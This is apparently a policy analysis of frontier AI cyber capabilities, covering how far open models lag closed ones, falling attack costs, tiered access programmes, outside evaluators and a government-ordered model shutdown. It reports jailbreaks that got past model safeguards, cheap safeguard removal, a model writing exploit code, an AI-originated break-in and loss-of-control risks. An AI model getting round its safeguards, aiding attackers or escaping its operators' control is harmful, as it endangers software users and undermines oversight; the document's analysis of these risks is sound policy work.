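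GLM-5.3 does seem to be better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, compares its scores with those of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April. In a test that involved building a complete attack on a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos in 56. In a second test, which required taking full control of various open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos on 6%. GLM-5.2 had scored zero.

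Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and Vonk estimates that removing them would cost about $1,200. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, so it has a commercial reason to make an open rival look dangerous. But the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

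A greater ability to attack has not obviously led to more attacks. In October, Stewart (2026) linked in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, to data showing that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This gives some support to the view that defenders will cope, but GLM-5.3 had been out for only a couple of months at that point, and victims often discover break-ins late.

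### How far open models lag behind

The time lag between closed models and open models of equal capability is more useful for policy than the gap between their best scores on a single day, because the lag approximates how long a withheld capability takes to become widely available.

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, estimated this lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, they took the best open model available and found the latest date when the best closed model was not clearly better. They compared models on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Because the index's scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from resampled results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This is a generous definition of catching up, and the lag grew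 from four months to six when they required the open model's best estimate to be higher.

Other methods of measuring the lag between open and closed models have other weaknesses. *How far behind are open models?* divides each benchmark into steps, usually of five percentage points, and compares the dates on which closed and open models first crossed each one. It leaves out steps that no open model has crossed yet, which may have the longest lags. When progress is fast, a short lag can also go with a large difference in ability. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model at the time scored 60 on the same index, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2.

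AISI tested models' hacking ability on 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from what a technically minded novice could do to what takes an expert with ten years' experience. AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks, one of which requires 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, up to step 11 and then stalled, with a final result about the same as Opus 4.5's. The simulated networks had no one defending them, so a high score does not mean that a model could break into a well-defended company. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) gives the newest estimate of the gap, based on an Epoch AI index of cyber benchmarks.

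| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General capability, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

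The true lag may be somewhat longer. Edwards and Emberson note that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that CAISI put the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, while AISI found it five months behind on its separate cyber tasks. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, which creates a smaller bias toward overstating the lag.

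The estimates for GLM-5.3 also seem to conflict. GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and nearly matched Mythos in Anthropic's attack-building tests. But six or seven months before GLM-5.3's release was January or February, when Mythos was not yet public. The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.3 is unusually good at building attacks and less good at the other skills in the index.

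The lag also shows no clear trend. AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks, which was six to ten months for most of 2025, had narrowed. But on Epoch AI's general measure, the lag averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and then rose to four. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the annual AI Index, reports that the performance gap reopened in 2025 after briefly closing the year before. Still, all of these lags are shorter than a year. For hacking, that is strong evidence against a policy that depends on the capability staying scarce for decades, and it favours plans that assume a restriction gives people a few months to prepare.

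### Falling costs

An attacker also has to be able to pay for the AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. For some scores, it has fallen much faster. The cost of getting 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, a rate of at least 80-fold a year.

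*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower figure of five- to tenfold a year. It also cites work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another. So 13 is a reasonable central figure, but it isn't reliable for any particular task.

AISI's cost figures for hacking tasks vary as widely. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12 on tasks that both models always solved. At that rate, the cost would fall about 15-fold in a year, close to Epoch AI's average. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months after Opus 4.5, cost only 28 cents on tasks for which Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Both models could solve these tasks easily, so the figures may be a poor guide to the cost of the hardest attacks.

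Cheap models also need less hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its research, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. Tracking chips in data centres can affect who trains the next large model, but it does little to restrict an old capability that runs on a gaming computer. The finding supports Toner's case against fixed-capability targets more directly than any of the lag estimates do.

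### Copying and theft

A developer can shorten the lag through distillation, which means sending many questions to a rival's model and training its own model on the answers. It never gets the rival model's weights and can learn only from the output it receives. The company that hosts the model can limit the number of questions and close suspicious accounts, but a copier who spreads the questions over many accounts is hard to tell from ordinary customers.

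Restricting access may slow copying as well as direct misuse. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it better at offensive cyber tasks than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading US models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If the models Moonshot learned from refused to help with hacking, their answers would contain few examples of it. But Zhipu's GLM-5.3 soon came close to Mythos at building attacks, even though Anthropic had given only about 200 organisations access to Mythos. Zhipu either developed the skill by itself or learned it from something more widely available.

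Theft is quicker and more complete. Someone with the weights has the whole model and can remove its safeguards without having to train anything. Weights can also leak without a break-in. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's first Llama model appeared online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request. The consequences depend heavily on who has the weights afterwards. A government that steals a model will probably keep it to itself, which changes the balance of power between states but doesn't help terrorists. If the thief publishes the weights, they are permanently available to everyone. This distinction seems right, and it is why Hendrycks and colleagues concentrate on public release.

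### How long an attacker has to wait

The lag and the fall in costs together give a rough idea of how long different attackers must wait. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that shows the scale of the costs. Mythos Preview and one researcher found a way to halve the effective key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate to become a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

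Let C be the cost of using the capability when it first appears, r the factor by which that cost falls each year, and B the attacker's budget, which is no more than C. After t years the cost is C ÷ r^t, so the attacker can afford it once t reaches ln(C/B) ÷ ln r. The attacker also needs a model without effective restrictions, which arrives after a lag of L years. Both clocks start on the same day, and the later one decides:

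waiting time ≈ max(L, ln(C/B) ÷ ln r)

With C at $100,000 and L at half a year, the waits in years are as follows.

| Attacker's budget | Costs fall 5-fold a year | Costs fall 13-fold a year | Costs fall 80-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $10,000 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| $1,000 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

If prices fall 13-fold a year, Epoch AI's rate, the restriction delays only attackers with more than about $28,000. Those with less still can't afford the attack when the open model arrives. If governments doubled the lag to a year, an attacker with $100,000 would wait six months longer, one with $10,000 just over a month longer, and one with $1,000 no longer. For expensive attacks, then, restriction mainly delays well-funded groups, which are also the most able to steal a model.

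Early restriction is most valuable for capabilities that make an attack cheap from the start. If an attack costs $1,000 on the day the capability appears, nearly any criminal can afford it, and only the lag prevents them from carrying it out.

The calculation assumes that costs fall steadily, that they fall as fast for attacks as for benchmarks, and that the open model will cost no more to run than the closed one would by then. It counts only the cost of computing, although the HAWK attack also needed a researcher who knew what to ask for. It also assumes that attackers work alone. A rich group can find a flaw and sell the method, so the poorest attackers may have to wait only until the richest group willing to sell can afford to find one.

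Theft replaces L with the time until the thief gets the weights. If that takes a month, the attacker with $100,000 waits one month instead of six. A customer who tricks a hosted model into ignoring its safeguards doesn't have to wait for an open model, so L is zero and someone with the full $100,000 can start at once. Neither method helps an attacker who can't pay for the computing, unless the attacker steals computing too. The budget then stops mattering, and the wait is whatever remains of L.

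### Whether defenders use the time

The HAWK result is a very good example of a useful head start. According to PostQuantum.com, HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack. The scheme was not yet in use, so nobody had to replace it. If the weakness had come to light a few years later, when banks and governments might have been relying on HAWK, they would have had to begin a long and expensive migration.

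Software that people already use is harder to fix. Defenders used the time that Mythos gave them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosures of software flaws after the model appeared. But the buffer ended when GLM-5.3 arrived in August, apparently with most of the known flaws still unpatched. Even by early November, Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the flaws it had disclosed to open-source projects. A longer restriction would have helped, but so would more people to write and check patches, and governments can pay for them without other countries' agreement.

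Security fixes can also help attackers for a while. Open-source projects often publish a fix before they send the update to users, and the fix shows where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let an attacker read files on the user's computer and steal saved passwords.

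This finding is the best evidence for putting resilience first. The model is already public, so new rules on access cannot remove the danger, but Mozilla could greatly reduce it by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them. The finding also shows a risk in giving defenders a head start. If they use the time to publish thousands of fixes that reach users slowly, attackers can learn from those fixes which flaws users are still exposed to.

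None of these figures carries over to biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. The need for materials and laboratory skill slows attackers, but defenders are slow too, because a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software patch. Slow defences and the chance of mass death are good reasons to hold back virology models longer than hacking models, even if the restriction eventually fails. But the same restriction hinders scientists who work on treatments, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want to exempt those who can prove who they are. Some of the most useful defences restrict materials instead. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous one whether or not the customer used AI.

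### Why loss of control is a separate question

All these calculations concern people who want to do harm and need a model to do it. If an AI system escapes its operators' control, there may be no attacker who has to wait for a cheaper copy. The danger would probably appear first in a frontier model inside the company that built it, before the lag begins, much as the break-in at Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own tests.

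Toner explicitly leaves this risk out of the argument for adaptation buffers. Toner has much less confidence that societies could adapt to it in time, because they have often learned to live with bad people having more powerful tools but have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues, however, include a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers among the risks that society could adapt to. Adaptation is plausible where organisations hand over decisions one at a time and can notice their mistakes, but much less plausible for a sudden failure.

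Because the risk is greatest at the frontier, a regulator has only a few developers to watch, and training the largest models can take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Toner therefore thinks chip export controls are useless against someone with eight graphics cards in a basement but much more realistic as a way to limit who can build frontier models. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose separate measures for this risk. Companies would cut dangerous systems off from outside networks, monitor them closely and limit their ability to hack. Between states, the proposal relies on deterrence. A government that feared a rival's attempt to build superintelligence could threaten to sabotage it, at first by covert cyberattack.

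Open weights could make loss of control either more or less likely. They let many more researchers study how models go wrong, which could lead to better methods of control. But if a published model turned out to be dangerous in itself, nobody could switch off every copy. And even if the leading company learned to control its systems, a short lag means that others would have equally capable ones within months, whether or not they could control them.

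## How developers grant access in tiers

A developer that hosts a model can let some customers do more with it than others. In June 2026 Anthropic began offering its strongest model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Anthropic said both were the same underlying model, but Mythos had the safeguards lifted in some areas. The newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share one model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

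The two versions differ in how they handle risky requests. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that Fable 5 blocked some requests about cybersecurity and biology and passed those users to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Such filters are hard to apply to cybersecurity because a defender who wants to know whether a flaw is dangerous and a criminal who wants to exploit it may ask for the same code. The developer can't tell them apart from the request alone, so it tries to find out who is asking.

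OpenAI can adjust two layers of protection: filters outside the model that screen requests, and the model's training to refuse some of them. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) set out two levels of access for vetted defenders. Daybreak Blue removes the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that has extra training in security work and refuses fewer requests. OpenAI compared the two levels on requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

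| Version | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference here, because the model still refused. Blue is more useful for ordinary defensive work, such as investigating a break-in, which the filters sometimes blocked too. In one of OpenAI's examples, the newest Red model explained how to bypass a Mac's password store and decrypt the browser's cookies, while the other three versions refused. A thief could use the same tool to get into someone's accounts, so vetting users carefully matters a lot.

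### From application to withdrawal

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, each of which includes recent Mythos models.

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
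| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individual applicants show a passport or other official photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number and describe their security work. The higher tiers require evidence of that work. A small testing firm, for example, can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted report.

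Applicants also have to protect their accounts, since a hacker who took over an approved account would get the same access. For Red Team Access, an organisation must attest that it uses phishing-resistant logins, controls its own devices, limits outgoing network traffic and runs background checks on its staff, though self-attestation is weaker than an inspection.

Approval lowers only the cyber safeguards, so the biology safeguards stay in place. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks. Customers may work on their own systems but need separate approval to work for clients. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

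Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's name for the rules behind Daybreak, works in much the same way. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen wider security. A commercial contract alone doesn't guarantee access to the specialised models. Since 1 September, individual members have had to use hardware security keys.

These checks verify applicants' identities much more easily than their intentions. A criminal with a genuine passport and a plausible story might well get into the lowest tier, and developers then have to rely on monitoring to catch them. Monitoring works less well on some platforms. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, does not yet support human review of automated safety warnings, so Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers with an exemption from its data-retention rules.

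Vetting also doesn't stop a model from misbehaving while an honest customer is using it. OpenAI acknowledges this risk. It advises customers to run security work in isolated environments and encourages them to turn on an automatic review that can stop destructive actions. After the break-in at Hugging Face, these precautions seem at least as important as verifying customers' identities.

### How quickly the circle widened

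When Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, it named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. In June, about 150 more organisations joined the first 50. The new organisations came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

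Choosing partners by how widely their software is used makes sense, because one repair at a big supplier protects all of its customers. But Anthropic also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and after the expansion it had admitted about 200.

Access widened faster after that. In August, Anthropic let large customers scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes but doesn't let users prompt the model. In October, it opened its verification programme for Mythos to individuals with an ordinary paid account. In six months, access had gone from about 50 hand-picked organisations to anyone who could pass the checks for Defense Access. By then the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 could build attacks nearly as well as Mythos Preview, which weakened the case for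 restricting access to models with that level of skill.

Developers can again limit access to a small group when they release a new model. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November for selected Daybreak Red customers, and plans to extend it to the rest. *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures that the model reproduced 1,724 known Linux flaws and built working attacks for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rated the new model "Critical" for cyber capability, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, "High".

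### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Early access has helped most where the organisation that found the flaws could also fix them. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that the restricted model helped defenders more than the earlier one did, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. GPT-6 Cyber later found another 81 serious Firefox flaws, and OpenAI says Mozilla began to release fixes soon after it received the reports.

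Progress has been much slower for open-source software. The May figures below come from Anthropic's progress report and its then-new disclosure dashboard. The November figures come from Anthropic's latest update.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
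| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over 23 weeks, the share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled, because Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and learned of only about 23 patches a week. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the flaws already reported, even if no more reports arrived. Maintainers have probably patched more flaws than Anthropic knows about, but a patch doesn't protect users until they install it.

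Much of the delay comes before Anthropic tells maintainers about a flaw. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the flaws, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 reviewed flaws to maintainers. It reported another 3,225 without the same independent check. In May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

In Claude Security's first three weeks, companies used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. At about the same time, Anthropic knew of only 97 patches from its open-source work with Mythos Preview. Anthropic explains that companies can change their own code directly, while open-source fixes usually need volunteers and a coordinated disclosure. The flaws companies patched may also have been less serious. Still, who controlled the code seems to have affected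 the speed of fixes more than which model found the flaws.

In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel, at least five in a mobile operating system and three critical ones in a database. OpenAI was still working with others to disclose and fix those flaws, but Google had already fixed a flaw that the model found in Chrome.

### What outsiders found

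Security expert Bruce Schneier criticized Anthropic's May report in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He wrote that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

Schneier was right about the patches. The claim about other models is harder to accept, at least for attacks. Anthropic reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. XBOW, a security company, called Mythos Preview a significant improvement over existing models on XBOW's own test.

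Anthropic has good reason to withhold details, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. But it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When the details come out, anyone can check them against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has altered them. The fingerprints don't let outsiders check whether the current totals are right.

About five months into the project, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared those totals. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Eighteen flaws had patches before Anthropic reported them. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic had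 reported a similar gap in May, when reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, confirmed that 90.6% of a sample of supposedly serious flaws were real but only 62.4% were serious.

By November the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms judged valid had risen to 94.2%. That figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Garrity cites Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl. Of five findings from Mythos, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real security flaw. Five findings are too few to refute Anthropic's rate, but they show how much checking a maintainer may have to do.

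Selective access has therefore helped some defenders a lot, but much of its potential benefit depends on repairs that nobody has made yet. Nobody knows how many attacks it has prevented, because we can't observe what attackers would have done if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April.

### Choosing who gets help

Axios calls Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because they now help decide which security companies have the best tools. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The labs also sell security products, so Anthropic is judging applications from companies that may compete with Claude Security. In October it accepted applications for security services in which customers never prompt the model and for some products with similar limits, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model freely. Claude Security's scans are limited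 in the same way, so the rule isn't plainly unfair, but no independent body checks how Anthropic treats its rivals.

The companies' main reply is that far more organisations will benefit indirectly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the company's partners will build the model into tools that hospitals and utilities already use. A customer who receives only patches or security alerts has much less chance to misuse the model than one who can ask it anything. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes the same approach with that company's security partners.

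This may suit a small hospital better than direct access would. The hospital buys most of its software, so it usually can't fix the flaws itself, and it may have nobody who can interpret the results. But it has to wait for its suppliers. On 21 August, more than four months after the first Glasswing partners got access, Anthropic still described the partners' tools as "coming soon". GLM-5.3 came out that same month.

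Both companies also subsidise defenders with credits for using AI. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion for defenders. Models can use these credits to write fixes, but volunteers still have to review the fixes unpaid. Projects that supply people may do more to relieve that bottleneck. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits founded one such project, Patch the Planet, which works with researchers and maintainers to turn findings into fixes. ITPro reports that more than 30 open-source projects, including curl and Python, had committed to it.

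Foreign companies have a more specific complaint. The first October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armed forces, intelligence agencies or police. The US government helps review new applicants for the top tier. The published target times don't distinguish by country or size, so it is unclear from them whether foreign and small organisations wait longest. Yet the order of admission favoured large American organisations, since all 11 partners named in April were based in the United States.

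The objection that the criteria are secret is weaker now that Anthropic publishes long lists of acceptable evidence and general reasons for refusal, although it doesn't say how much each reason counts. OpenAI's criteria are much vaguer. An applicant can hardly know in advance how to prove an "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

Applicants have had some recourse after a refusal. In an earlier version of the programme's page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, Anthropic admitted that it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake and offered an appeal form. The October version lets unsuccessful applicants apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. That is quick, but Anthropic still makes the decision. A firm that loses a contract because of a mistaken refusal might reasonably want someone else to review it.

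### Tiers by design

Before any of these programmes took their present form, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed deliberately giving defenders an advantage. In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), it called this "differential access" and described three increasingly strict approaches. Developers would promote access to the less risky cyber capabilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny nearly everyone access to the most dangerous. Even under the strictest approach, some defenders would get access first so they could prepare for attackers who later had similar capabilities. Glasswing began close to the strictest approach, and Anthropic's present programme looks more like managed access.

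Toh and Jain propose a three-tier system that would leave developers less say over access. Independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, would define the tiers and certify where each model belongs. Small teaching models would stay open to everyone. More capable models for research and business would require registration, and the strongest of those might require proof of identity. Frontier models would be available only to vetted organisations for approved purposes.

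They would judge each system by its capability, its autonomy, the possible consequences in its field, and its intended use and safety record. They would then assign it the highest tier that any of these factors indicates. A school tutoring program might therefore end up in the top tier if it could act for long periods with little supervision.

Under that rule, Fable 5.2 would probably belong in the top tier too, because good safeguards can ease the conditions within a tier but can't move a model to a lower one. The public would lose a model that is useful for ordinary programming and office work to prevent uses that Anthropic already tries to filter out. Sorting requests seems better than sorting whole models as long as the filters work. If people could easily get past them, Toh and Jain's stricter rule would be more attractive.

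Tiered access relies on know-your-customer checks, which banks use to identify their customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes extending these checks to cloud companies. The companies would identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, keep records and report high-risk customers to the US government. Unlike a chip seller, a cloud provider can cut a customer off immediately.

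Checks by cloud providers could cover people who have no contact with a model's developer. Someone can download GLM-5.3 without applying to anyone, but may still rent the chips to run it. But Egan and Heim focused mainly on the development of new frontier models, which takes far more computing power than running an existing one. A computing threshold set for training would miss most attackers, and one low enough to catch them would also cover huge numbers of ordinary businesses. Neither threshold would affect someone with suitable hardware at home.

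### Access for outside evaluators

Defenders mostly need answers about their own code, while evaluators must check whether a developer's account of its model is true. Evaluators may therefore need to test unreleased versions, examine the model's internal workings or talk to staff. This access creates different risks, so it needs its own rules.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, worked out a set of such rules for RUSI with 39 experts. Their Access–Risk Matrix covers six kinds of access, from plain querying to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure. For each kind, it rates the severity of seven risks:

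- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities;
- tampering with the model;
- ways round its safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- stolen login details;
- access that persists when it shouldn't.

The developer and evaluator can then agree on precautions that fit the test, such as a time limit or access to only the data it needs. Hurel and colleagues also complain that developers' security worries leave evaluators without the information they need, even though Google supported the project and frontier labs took part. The matrix doesn't cover open models or access for government regulators.

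Anthropic went further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for six METR staff. It compared them to resident bank examiners, the supervisors who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because bank examiners have legal authority to be there, while METR depends on the company's permission.

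In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A developer's right to redact a report can matter a great deal even if it can't veto the report, as with METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic. METR could still tell readers about the redactions and publish its criticism of Anthropic's August risk report. This arrangement is much better than one that lets the developer suppress an evaluation, though outsiders have to take part of the assessment on trust. Delays can also make a report less useful. Developers now replace their models every few months, so a warning published three months late may concern a model that most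 customers no longer use.

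## Government control over the release of models

In April and May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their strongest models. By the end of June, the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw a model that the public was already using and had persuaded OpenAI to delay a launch. Congress had not passed a law specifically for either purpose. Since then, the dispute has been about whether the government should have this power and what rules it should have to follow.

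### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would therefore not be covered.

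A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days and then work with them to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. The order sets no limit on how long the partners then have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month. News reports often mistakenly describe the 30 days as a wait before public release, rather than before release to the partners.

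The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" under these provisions, so a developer can refuse to take part without violating the order. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer can't use it to sue if officials are slow or reject a partner it wanted.

Early access could help with the shortage of people to check and fix flaws, which limited Project Glasswing. The order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate scanning, confirm flaws and distribute patches. It also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that all this relies on existing budgets, and that the Treasury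 had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. It adds that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a big developer declines to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. A government store of sensitive details about the strongest models would also be an attractive target for spies.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners on 9 June. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received a directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

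Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The letter's legal basis was export control, which in American law can cover giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as well as shipping it abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of its kind of export control powers. The department has long controlled exports of encryption, but the Atlantic Council article argues that export controls are meant for defined uses, such as building a weapon, and are poorly suited to a service that millions of people use for ordinary work.

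Officials did not explain the danger in the letter. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that they had given it only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The company objected that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, no frontier developer could release anything.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

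If those tests are right, the shutdown did little to protect the public. The directive left Opus 4.8 online, so anyone could repeat Amazon's demonstration on it. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action.

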